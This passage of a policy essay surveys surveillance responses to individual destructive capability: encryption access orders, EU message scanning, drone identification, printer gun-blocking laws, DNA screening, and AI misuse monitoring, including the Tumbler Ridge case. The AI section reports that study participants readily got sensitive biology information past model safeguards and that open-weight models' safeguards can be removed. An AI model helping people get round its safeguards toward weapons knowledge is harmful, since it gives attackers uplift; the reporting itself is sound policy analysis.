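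The FBI also overstated how many phones it had been unable to open. It reported nearly 7,800 in one year, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. The Washington Post put the true number between 1,000 and 2,000. That is still a lot of investigations, and a contractor's expensive method for unlocking one model of phone won't help a local police force open a different one.

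### Australia's act and Britain's orders

Australia went further in December 2018, when its parliament passed the Assistance and Access Act. Officials can ask a company for voluntary help, order it to use an ability it already has, or order it to build a new one. The act forbids orders that would create a "systemic weakness", but allows a weakness that affects only the technology of a particular target. Critics doubted that engineers could always weaken a target's technology without creating a systemic weakness. The first annual reports, which covered use by police but not by the intelligence services, listed a few dozen voluntary requests and no order to build anything new.

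In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. In early 2025 the government secretly gave Apple a notice concerning Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to a user's iCloud data on the user's own devices. Apple withdrew the setting in Britain in February 2025. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that Apple appears in effect to have complied by doing so. Apple can now read much more of its British customers' iCloud data if it receives a lawful request.

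The original order reportedly covered users worldwide, which prompted a response from the American government. President Trump compared it to something one hears about in China, and Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review. Britain later limited its demand to British users, and Apple went back to court to fight that version too, according to Constantin (2026), in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*.

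On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about secret surveillance, confirmed that the notice existed. The government had argued that confirming this would damage national security. The judges replied that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*. They did not decide whether the notice was lawful, and a hearing on that is expected in the first half of 2027. Users outside Britain could still turn on the setting in late November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

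In its defence, which Martin quotes, the government says that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that "the online world is no different". It adds that elected governments and judges should make such decisions, not technology companies. The second point is strong, because companies like Apple are not elected. The comparison with a house search is weaker, because police can break down one door without changing the locks on every other house, while a way into a company's product applies to everyone who uses it.

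In 2018, two officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, tried to answer this objection by suggesting that a messaging company could silently add a police officer to a suspect's chat without changing the encryption. But the app would have to hide the extra participant, so users could no longer trust it to show who was in any conversation. An intruder who gained control of this function could also join other chats.

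Something similar had already happened in Greece in 2004 and 2005, when unknown intruders used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's network to listen in on about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

### The European Union and message scanning

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order a service to search its users' messages for child sexual abuse material, even in end-to-end encrypted chats. Searching encrypted chats would have meant scanning messages on users' devices. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament rejected the idea, as did the member states after years of negotiation.

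Apple had tried device scanning voluntarily. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would compare photos with fingerprints of known abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. To limit mistakes, it would review an account only after about 30 matches. Within two weeks researchers had extracted the fingerprinting software from the phone and made harmless pictures with identical fingerprints. Apple shelved the plan in September and abandoned it the next year.

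A temporary exemption from EU privacy rules let companies scan messages voluntarily. According to Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026), Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo do so. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026) reports that talks on extending the exemption broke down in March 2026 because members of the European Parliament insisted on changing its scope. The exemption expired on 3 April.

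Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, expressed grave concern about the lapse, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*. Companies' reports give investigators evidence of crimes whose victims are often too young or too frightened to call the police. Police may learn of a would-be bomber from a friend, but they cannot count on such a tip when an abused child may have nobody to tell except the abuser.

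The exemption returned in July, but only for messages without end-to-end encryption. Parliament had added that limit, and the member states accepted it to restore the rules quickly. The new version lasts until 3 April 2028 and excludes WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). A surveillance power had lapsed for over three months and returned in a narrower form, contrary to what the popular version of the ratchet theory predicts.

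Negotiators have still not agreed on a permanent law. The Council, which represents the member states, wants to let companies scan everyone, while Parliament wants authorities to be able to make companies scan suspects. At least nine governments want scanning to cover known images, new images and attempts to groom children, according to a German diplomatic cable summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Parliament would allow searches only for known images and only with prior approval. The choice of material affects accuracy as well as privacy, because software that guesses whether an image is new abuse, or whether a conversation is grooming, has a much worse base-rate problem than software that matches known files.

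The negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out. But on 2 December 2026 Reuter reported that a leaked draft from Ireland, which chairs the Council, would remove the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German lawyers' association warned that companies could then scan content on users' devices. The next round of talks is due on 8 December. If that round fails, the temporary rules, which exclude encrypted messages, will still apply until 2028.

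Both sides lobbied hard in the week before that meeting. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, told the Irish government that children would be at risk without a quick agreement, according to *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O’Keeffe, 2026). Nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to give up indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), written by a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law.

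The EU's plan to scan messages for child abuse material is probably the most ambitious message-scanning plan that democratic governments have seriously considered. Child abuse is an old crime that phones and the internet have made easier to record and share. A system built to find this material could later search for bomb instructions, but the plan did not arise from fear of individuals with powerful weapons, so it should not be counted as a response to the spread of destructive capability.

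### Breaking into criminals' phones

European police also read encrypted messages by targeting services that sold modified phones to people who wanted secrecy. One such service, EncroChat, charged about €1,000 for a phone, plus €1,500 for six months of service.

| Service | Users | How police read the messages | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EncroChat | About 60,000 | French and Dutch police got into the servers in 2020 and sent hidden software to the phones | 6,558 arrests worldwide by mid-2023, and nearly €900 million seized or frozen |
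| Sky ECC | About 170,000 | Belgian, Dutch and French police intercepted and decrypted the traffic, reading some of it live in early 2021 | 48 arrests in Belgium on the first day of raids, and many more later |
| Anom | About 12,000 devices | The FBI secretly ran the service, which copied every message to the police | More than 800 arrests by June 2021 |

After the FBI shut down a phone company that served criminals, an informant offered the bureau a new product, Anom, and sold it through trusted distributors. Australian police helped run the operation. Drug traffickers recommended Anom to one another. Police read about 27 million messages and said they had prevented more than 100 killings.

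Defendants challenged the evidence in many countries, mostly without success. The Court of Appeal in London ruled in 2021 that the French software had copied EncroChat messages from storage on the phones. If it had intercepted them in transmission, British law would have barred their use as evidence. French authorities treated the method as a defence secret, so defendants could not properly check how investigators had collected the messages. In 2024 the EU's highest court held that prosecutors could obtain such data from another country without first asking a judge, if their own law allowed this in a similar domestic case. It also held that courts must exclude evidence that is likely to weigh heavily in the verdict if the defendant cannot effectively challenge it. Australia's parliament passed a law confirming that police had collected the Anom messages lawfully, and the country's High Court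 upheld that law in 2025.

These operations were themselves mass surveillance, because police read the messages of all or most users of a service. They worked because so many of those users were criminals. The EncroChat operation led to roughly one arrest for every nine users, a far higher rate than a search of the general public could produce. Police also read the messages of EncroChat users who had committed no crime.

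These successes weaken the claim that police need a way into every phone to fight organised crime. They are much less relevant to lone attackers, who have no drug shipments to arrange and can use a free app that hundreds of millions of innocent people also use. Police can still hack a lone attacker's phone, but only after something else has made them suspicious. Hacking also gives the government a reason to leave flaws in phones unrepaired, including flaws that criminals may find.

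### Why most democracies have stopped short

Governments need encryption too. In 2024 American investigators discovered that Chinese state hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into at least nine US phone companies. The hackers took huge numbers of call records and listened to the calls of a small number of officials and politicians. They also reached the companies' systems for court-ordered wiretaps, the kind of system the 1994 law requires. A foreign government with a list of tapped numbers can work out which of its spies the Americans have found.

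That December, officials from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency advised the public to use encrypted messaging, and the agency told senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted services. The FBI still wanted companies to be able to answer warrants. The breach made the danger of built-in access much harder to dismiss, but nobody has shown publicly that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems, so it isn't proven that the 1994 law caused it.

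The breach supported a warning cryptographers had given since the 1990s: nobody knows how to build a way in that only the right people can use. Technology companies can also threaten to leave a country, as WhatsApp did in 2024 when it told an Indian court it would go if the government made it break encryption. India's rules require large messaging services to identify the first sender of a message when a court or authorised official orders it, but don't require them to disclose its contents.

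Courts have set limits as well. In 2017 Russia's security service ordered Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six users it suspected of terrorism. Telegram said it could not do so without weakening encryption for everyone. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) that such a requirement was disproportionate and violated the right to privacy. By then Russia had left the Council of Europe, the court's parent body, and could ignore the judgment, but Britain's tribunal has to take it into account when it considers the Apple notice.

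None of these limits is reliable alone. Britain has independent courts, a free press and many cryptographers, and it still issued its order in secret. Pressure from the American government, which had a clear interest in protecting an American company and its users, seems to have done more to narrow the order than any British institution did. A messaging firm from a small country might not have had a government able to protect it in this way.

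Autocracies face less resistance, and many have broader aims. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* notes that China's counter-terrorism law requires telecom and internet companies to help the authorities decrypt data. Iran has blocked Signal since 2021. Officials in such countries cite terrorism, but the same powers let them read the messages of journalists and opposition parties, so the restrictions are poor evidence that terrorism prompted them. Russia blocked Telegram in 2018 after it refused to hand over its encryption keys. Millions of Russians kept using it, and the government lifted the ban two years later. The government has since restricted WhatsApp and Telegram calls, and from September 2025 it required sellers to install Max, a state-backed messenger, on new phones.

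## Commercial drones and 3D-printed guns: rules built into the machine

Apple's abandoned plan to check photos on iPhones would have built enforcement into the phone. Governments have gone further with drones and 3D printers. They require most drones to broadcast an identity in flight, and in 2026 two American states passed laws that could require 3D printers to block gun designs. These rules are a form of chokepoint control in which the product is the chokepoint, so they can work even when millions of people own it. They fail if owners can alter the product or build their own.

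### The threat from drones

From 2016, Islamic State fighters in Iraq and Syria modified shop-bought quadcopters to drop grenades. Brookings cites a count of 440 armed drone attacks by non-state groups, 99 percent of them between August 2016 and March 2020. All but seven were in the Middle East and North Africa.

In Europe, suspected drones have mostly caused disruption, and the authorities first had trouble finding out whether a drone was there and who was flying it. Reported sightings closed Gatwick airport, near London, for about 33 hours in December 2018 and affected some 140,000 passengers. The police arrested an innocent couple, never found a culprit, and could not rule out that there had been no drone. In September 2025, sightings shut Copenhagen airport for nearly four hours, and similar reports interrupted flights at Munich and Brussels that autumn. Some officials suspected Russia,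 but investigators publicly confirmed few of the sightings.

### Registration and broadcast identification

The United States began registering hobbyists' drones in December 2015. Owners of drones heavier than 250 grams had to give the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) their name and address and mark the aircraft with a registration number. In May 2017 a federal appeals court struck the rule down for recreational fliers, because Congress had forbidden the FAA to regulate model aircraft. Congress restored the rule seven months later.

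European Union countries have registered drone operators since the end of 2020, including owners of many lighter drones with cameras. In January 2026 Britain lowered the drone weight at which pilots must pass an online test from 250 grams to 100 grams.

China has required drone owners to register under their real names since 2017, at first only for drones of 250 grams or more. A standard that took effect in May 2026 builds this rule into new drones, which should not fly until their owners have registered and activated them.

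Registration collects data on everyone who complies, almost all of them harmless, but someone planning an attack can ignore it. Activation locks prevent buyers of shop-bought drones from skipping registration, but they don't affect home-built drones. Skyler Philippi preferred to build his own drone for the planned attack in Nashville.

Broadcast identification, which the FAA calls Remote ID, works like a number plate that also gives the driver's position. During flight, the drone sends out a serial number or temporary code, its location, height and speed, the time, and the location of the pilot or the take-off point. Anyone nearby can read the signal with a phone app because it uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, but only the authorities can match the number to a name.

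The FAA's original proposal, in 2019, would also have made drones report over the internet to private companies, which would have kept the data for six months. The FAA dropped this requirement after receiving tens of thousands of public comments. The final rule lets people nearby receive data from every compliant flight, but does not itself create a national record of flights. China's rules also provide for drones to report over a network to a government platform, which gives the regulator such a record.

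The owner of a drone-racing business challenged the American Remote ID rule as warrantless surveillance. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2022, reasoning that pilots generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in a drone's location during flight. A year earlier, judges had ruled against Baltimore's aerial filming, objecting to the storage of weeks of movements. The Remote ID case involved no stored records, but the two rulings would be harder to reconcile if police began to collect and keep the broadcasts.

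Identification is most useful for separating harmless drones from suspicious ones, so its value depends on how many harmless fliers comply. Suppose 1,000 drones fly near an airport in a month, and one is hostile and doesn't broadcast its identity. If 950 of the others broadcast theirs, guards have 50 suspicious drones to worry about, but if only 600 do, they have 400. An attacker can still defeat the system by broadcasting a false identity.

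There is little public evidence on compliance. The FAA put off enforcing its Remote ID rule for six months, until March 2024, partly because fliers were having trouble buying the add-on modules for older drones. The GAO reported in 2024 that the police departments it interviewed knew little about Remote ID or how to use it. The rule does little for security if police don't read the broadcasts, though neighbours can still use them to find the pilot.

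### Geofencing and import limits

Geofencing uses a drone's satellite positioning to keep it out of forbidden areas. It doesn't need to send any data to the authorities, so it restricts fliers without monitoring them. Brookings favoured this kind of limit because attackers are unlikely to obey international rules on AI, while a few manufacturers can program limits into their aircraft.

The Chinese company DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones, began adding geofences, software limits on where its drones can fly, more than a decade ago. In 2017 it put parts of Iraq and Syria off limits, though users could bypass the block by altering the software. In January 2025 DJI replaced most of its hard limits in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss, having already done much the same in Europe. DJI said that responsibility belonged with the pilot and that Remote ID now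 gave the authorities a way to enforce the rules. American law had never required geofencing, so DJI was free to remove it.

In this case, identification, which covers every flier, replaced a control that acted only on aircraft near forbidden areas. This is weak evidence that identification led DJI to drop the control, since the company also had commercial reasons to stop blocking its customers' flights.

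The United States has also restricted supply. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve radio equipment, added foreign-made drones and their main components to its list of security risks. New models now need an exemption to be approved for sale, but people may keep flying old ones. The main fear was that foreign governments could use the drones to spy or could cut off supplies. Import limits give regulators no data on who is flying and do little about drones already in the country.

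### Powers to bring drones down

Until 2018, most American officials who shot down a drone or intercepted its control signal risked breaking federal laws against destroying aircraft and wiretapping. A law passed that October exempted the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security when they protected certain sites and events. It generally let them keep intercepted communications for no more than 180 days. The exemption was temporary, and Congress later repeatedly extended it for short periods.

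More than 30 governors asked Congress for wider counter-drone powers in September 2025, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). That December, President Trump signed the SAFER SKIES Act as part of the annual defence law. The act renewed federal counter-drone powers through 2028, according to Route Fifty's *Defense law includes expanded counter-drone authority* (2026). It also lets state and local police and prison officers detect, track, seize, disable or destroy drones that pose a credible threat. Autonomy Global's *Breaking the Law Within the Law* reports that officers must first complete training and certification, for which the FBI has set up a national centre.

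The federal government issued an interim rule for these local counter-drone operations on 1 July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). The wireless industry group CTIA has asked the FCC to reconsider related decisions, arguing that one conflicts with the commission's own interpretation of what counts as jamming. Drones share the airwaves with phones and other equipment, so a jammer can affect people unconnected to the drone.

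Germany's cabinet responded to the closures at Munich within days by approving a bill in October 2025 that would let the federal police shoot down or jam dangerous drones.

| Measure | Whose data it collects | Effect on an offending drone |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Every owner who complies | None in flight, unless activation depends on it |
| Broadcast identification | Every compliant drone and pilot in range of a receiver | Helps police find the pilot |
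| Geofencing | Nobody's, if the check runs on the drone | Stops it or warns the pilot |
| Import limits | Nobody's | None, but keeps new models off the market |
| Radio detection | Every drone whose signals the sensor can read | Locates it, and sometimes its pilot |
| Jamming, seizure or shooting down | Nobody's, beyond the detection needed first | Ends the flight |

Counter-drone teams harden airports and stadiums against attack, as the cost comparison predicts when attackers have few worthwhile targets. But the teams have to monitor lawful drones to find a hostile one. Extending counter-drone powers from a few federal agencies to thousands of police forces therefore extends monitoring, at least around the places they protect.

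### Why printed guns escape the usual controls

American gun law relies on licensed manufacturers to put a serial number on the frame or receiver, the part that federal law treats as the gun, and on licensed dealers to check the buyer's background. A home-made "ghost gun" has no serial number, and there may be no seller to run a background check.

Many ghost guns have come from kits that buyers finish at home. In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule covering some of these kits and unfinished frames. On 26 March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, with Justice Neil Gorsuch writing for the majority (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok*, 2025). The vote was 7 to 2, and the court left room for later challenges over particular products (Howe, *Supreme Court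 upholds regulation on “ghost guns”*).

The ruling restores regulators' control over kits because a company sells them, but it has much less effect on someone who prints a frame from ordinary plastic. Suppressing the designs has not worked either. In May 2013 the State Department ordered an activist group to take down its plans for a printed pistol, but people had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times.

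3D printers have become common too. According to a trade association quoted in *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026), the number worldwide has grown from about 30,000 in 2012 to over 3 million, and some cost only a few hundred dollars. Lieb also writes that police reported to the federal government roughly 1,600 privately made guns recovered in crimes in 2017 and almost 27,500 in 2023. Those totals include kit guns, and the Justice Department did not say how many were printed.

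About a third of US states ban or regulate home-made guns, but the police may not learn that someone has printed one until after a crime. The campaign group Everytown (2025) concluded that the most effective step would be to make printers unable to print guns, regardless of what files people can find.

### The New York and California laws

To print an object, a person gives a digital model to a program called a slicer, which cuts the model into layers and writes a list of movements for the printer. A check for guns could examine the model in the slicer or the movements in the printer's own software. *C3PO* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2018) also proposed putting three cameras inside the printer and stopping the job once software recognised a weapon taking shape.

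New York's governor signed the first law of this kind on 27 May 2026, as part of the state budget. Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA* sets up a working group of experts to recommend standards for technology that checks each file and blocks the making of guns and certain gun parts. It covers both 3D printers and machines that cut objects out of solid material. State officials then have nine months to write rules, and may keep a library of gun files for developers to use. If the group finds that blocking is not technically feasible, no rules are needed until it finds otherwise. According to Fortune (2026), the requirement would begin in 2029 at the earliest.

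California passed a weaker version. The June draft would have created a state list of approved printers, banned the sale of others from December 2029, and made it a crime to disable the block in order to make guns, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). The final act, which became law on 26 September 2026, dropped both the list and the crime. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), any requirements depend on ASTM International, a private standards body. From July 2027 the state's justice department must check every three months whether ASTM has published a standard showing that blocking is feasible. If it has, the department has two years to issue its own requirements, and a sales ban follows one year later. Even if the department finds a standard at its first check, the ban could start as late as mid-2030. If ASTM has published no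 such standard by July 2029, the department can stop checking.

Legislators in Washington State introduced a similar bill in 2026, as Tom's Hardware's *California bill would restrict 3D printer sales to state-approved models* (2026) reported.

### Whether a printer can recognise a gun

Supporters have a good answer to the claim that the technology does not exist. Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing* tested detection software on design files for 28 devices that turn Glock pistols into machine guns. The researchers disguised the files by rotating the objects, roughening their surfaces and rebuilding the designs from scratch, then mixed them with files for harmless objects.

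Matching exact file fingerprints did no better than chance, because any edit changes the fingerprint. A second method calculated how each object's surface would vibrate if struck. Turning or rebuilding the model barely changes these vibrations. This method missed 2 of about 4,000 disguised devices, flagged none of 1,000 harmless objects, and took about a tenth of a second per file on a laptop.

No false alarms in 1,000 tests means, with 95 percent confidence, a false-alarm rate below about 0.3 percent. If 3 million printers each made 100 objects a year, that rate could still block 900,000 harmless prints annually. The researchers say a deployed system should raise fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 prints, which would cut the number to below 30,000. If one print in 100,000 were a gun part, printers would be asked to make 3,000 gun parts a year, and the system could still block up to ten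 harmless prints for each one. A wrongly blocked print is a nuisance, but if the printer also reported it to the police, an innocent person would come under suspicion.

The larger weakness is that the software recognises only catalogued designs and disguised copies of them. Weinberg (2026), who once oversaw trust and safety at a 3D-printing service, points out that guns are simply mechanical objects. A gun's safety switch looks much like a door switch, and even expensive engineering software cannot tell what a spring is for. The Columbia researchers agree that new designs are the hard case. Their results weaken Weinberg's objection that small changes easily defeat matching, but not the objection that a skilled designer can invent a new part and share it with everyone else.

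Weinberg also compares 3D printers with paper printers, many of which are designed not to copy banknotes. Paper printers come from a few companies that discourage tampering. Desktop 3D printers, however, descend from open designs that owners expect to modify, and anyone can build one from parts and load free software without the check. Schneier (2026), in *3D Printer Surveillance*, likens the plan to copy protection for films and music, another attempt to stop general-purpose computers from doing particular things.

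Although blocking can be evaded, it could stop some teenagers from printing guns while barely affecting gun traffickers. Many teenagers would buy an ordinary printer and use the software that came with it. Everytown's examples, which the California committee quotes, include a San Jose teenager with 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns. Nobody has yet measured how many people who print guns are like these teenagers and how many are like the traffickers.

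### Watching what people make

The effect on lawful users depends on where the check runs. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that most printers' chips are too weak to turn a list of movements back into a shape and compare it with a library. Manufacturers would then have to send every file to a remote server or allow their printers to work only with an approved slicer. A server would receive files for prototypes, prosthetics and toys as well as guns. An approved slicer could keep files private, but owners would depend on the manufacturer's software, even after the manufacturer stopped updating it.

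EFF says New York's law has no safeguard against the most intrusive kind of scanning. It also warns that companies or governments could use the same system to block copies of trademarked parts or objects they consider obscene. These uses are speculative, but blocking a new category would only require changing the list. From the start, the system could mistake toy guns and film props for real guns, and California exempts only printers used exclusively to make props for the entertainment industry.

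American courts may give users little protection against such rules. The California committee describes a 2026 ruling by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, that gun-printing code counts as protected speech only if a challenger shows that it expresses something. The committee was unsure how courts would treat blocking software, which restricts machines that can make far more than guns.

A device rule can replace surveillance if the device enforces the rule itself and keeps no record, as when a drone stops at a geofence. It extends surveillance if the device reports what people do, as Remote ID does and a cloud-based print check would. For drones, rules that require reporting have spread further so far. For printed guns, the cost comparison would predict mass surveillance, since printers are common and possible targets are everywhere. But American states relied for years on punishment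 and rules for sellers, and both new laws could lead to no action if the technology falls short. This counts against the prediction, although a pistol threatens a state far less than the weapons Bostrom had in mind.

Companies that screen DNA orders and AI developers that block dangerous requests have an advantage over printer makers, because their checks run on their own computers, where customers cannot remove them. Those computers also receive every request, including harmless ones.

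## AI misuse: what individuals can now do, and who is watching

The case for watching what people ask AI rests largely on uplift, the extra harm they can do with its help. Researchers measure it by giving some novices AI and others only the internet, then comparing how well the two groups do.

### What AI adds in biology

The largest public laboratory trial of this kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, lasted eight weeks. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. So few people finished that the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. In a pooled analysis of all five tasks, AI made success at a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

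AI helped most with growing cells. About 69 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without it, and they did so about six days sooner. But the models often recommended the wrong materials, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers, so the filters cannot explain the weak results.

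Novices gain far more when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and coding tasks relevant to biological weapons, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI made them about four times as accurate. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken, but the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes a question. AI working alone often did better than novices using it, so people who learn to use it well may gain more. Almost 90 percent of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

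AI errors explain part of the gap between the two trials, and newer models probably make fewer. The rest comes from physical work, which a chatbot can explain but can't do for the user. The laboratory trial also supplied equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. Neither trial tested the much stronger models of late 2026, or novices with months to practise.

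AI companies run their own tests before they release a model. In 2025 Anthropic reported that when planning how to acquire a biological weapon, novices using its Claude Opus 4 model scored about two and a half times as high as those without it. This was one reason Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier trials of this sort were very small, some with only eight to ten participants.

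### Bombs and hacking

Documented misuse has so far involved more familiar weapons. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. The FBI said he had researched explosives with an AI chatbot. An accomplice had shipped him large amounts of ammonium nitrate. The case shows that attackers use AI, but people built such bombs long before chatbots existed, so he may not have needed it.

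Hacking has no laboratory stage, so an AI agent can both explain an attack and carry it out, as in the theft of Mexican government data. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its software to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms.

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was unclear whether the model was much better at finding flaws in practice.

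Defenders as well as attackers benefit from better tools for finding software flaws, because defenders can repair the flaws they find. Better tools for exploiting flaws mostly help attackers, especially against organisations that have been slow to install repairs for known flaws.

### Screening DNA orders

Even with flawless instructions, someone making a virus needs the genetic material, and most people who want synthetic DNA order it from a company. In 2002 scientists built poliovirus from chemically made DNA. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), private organisations then took the first steps against misuse, and by the mid-2000s had developed screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily. The software compares each order with sequences from dangerous germs and toxins, and careful suppliers also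 check who the customer is.

Screening remained voluntary for most American suppliers for two decades. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, which NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes in detail. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must:

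- screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with software that the US standards agency NIST has verified
- verify their customers
- report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. They must block any job that verified screening software has not authorised, except during limited offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

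The policy exempts private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money, a group that includes almost anyone likely to order DNA for an attack. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and exempt customers may screen everybody, but they don't have to. A later president can also change the policy without asking Congress. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to merge two pending bills into a law covering every supplier. According to AEI, a think tank, one of the Senate proposals would require screening by all suppliers that sell to American customers, and would test them with simulated attacks. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening.

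| Place | Instrument | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Executive policy of November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, and the suppliers they use |
| European Union | Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025 | Nobody until Parliament and the member states agree; it would then require suppliers to screen |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, since suppliers follow it voluntarily |

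American rules could still have effects abroad. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that if foreign suppliers must screen to sell in the United States, many countries may end up with screening without negotiating a treaty.

When only some suppliers screen orders, screening helps only if attackers cannot tell where the gaps are. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030 that more than 80 percent of suppliers would screen, and 90 percent would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 90 percent of the suppliers that screen recognised a dangerous order, about 72 percent of all suppliers would stop it. That would probably stop a buyer who picked a supplier at random, but not one who knew which suppliers did not screen. The targets therefore also include keeping would-be attackers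 uncertain about which suppliers would let an order through.

Based on the cost comparison, we would expect governments to use chokepoint control for DNA orders, because there are few enough suppliers to regulate and they can record every buyer. Governments are slowly moving toward this. The records will cover many innocent scientists, but far fewer people than use chatbots.

### The months in which defences can adapt

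Anthropic could restrict Mythos because the model ran on computers the company controlled, but it could not stop other developers from building an equally capable model and releasing it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and remove its safeguards. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were some months behind the strongest public models.

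Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, argued in 2025 that governments should treat this delay as an "adaptation buffer". Once a leading company demonstrates a dangerous ability, everyone else knows it will soon be widely available and can use the time to repair software, stock vaccines or pass laws. The delay may vary with the ability. If open models usually trail by three months, and Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, open models that kept to the old trend would take about ten months to match it. They would match it sooner if other developers learned from the breakthrough.

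The delay before open models catch up protects only those who use it to prepare. If open models catch up in six months, a hospital that takes nine months to install repairs is unprotected for the last three. The screening policy has the same problem. It takes full effect 11 months after the White House issued it, and open models may well match those sold in November 2026 before then.

Companies can also shorten the delay. On 9 June 2026, two months after restricting Mythos, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model. The public's access to the full hacking ability therefore depends on how well Anthropic can recognise dangerous requests, which requires it to examine every request.

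### From a chat to a police report

A chatbot company receives every message because its own computers produce the replies. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) says companies may keep account details, whole conversations and their conclusions about the user. A chatbot connected to someone's email or web browser may also have access to private messages, browsing history and passwords.

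A classifier, usually a smaller AI model, scores messages for signs of particular kinds of misuse, such as planning violence or asking for help with a weapon. If the score passes a threshold, the system can block the answer or send the conversation to an employee. A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous users but also sends employees many more harmless conversations.

The employee decides whether the user has broken the company's rules, and whether to warn them, close the account or take further action. The Logic reported in 2026 that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told police only when it saw a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

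### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier for misuse connected with violence, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy puts balance between privacy and public*. OpenAI's automated system had flagged messages that mentioned gun violence. Employees discussed whether to tell the police, but managers decided the messages did not meet the company's threshold for doing so.

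Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's head of global policy, defended that decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, writing that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" at the time (O'Leary 2026). She said OpenAI had since relaxed its criteria, because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a method or a date, and that it would have reported the account under the new ones. She also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

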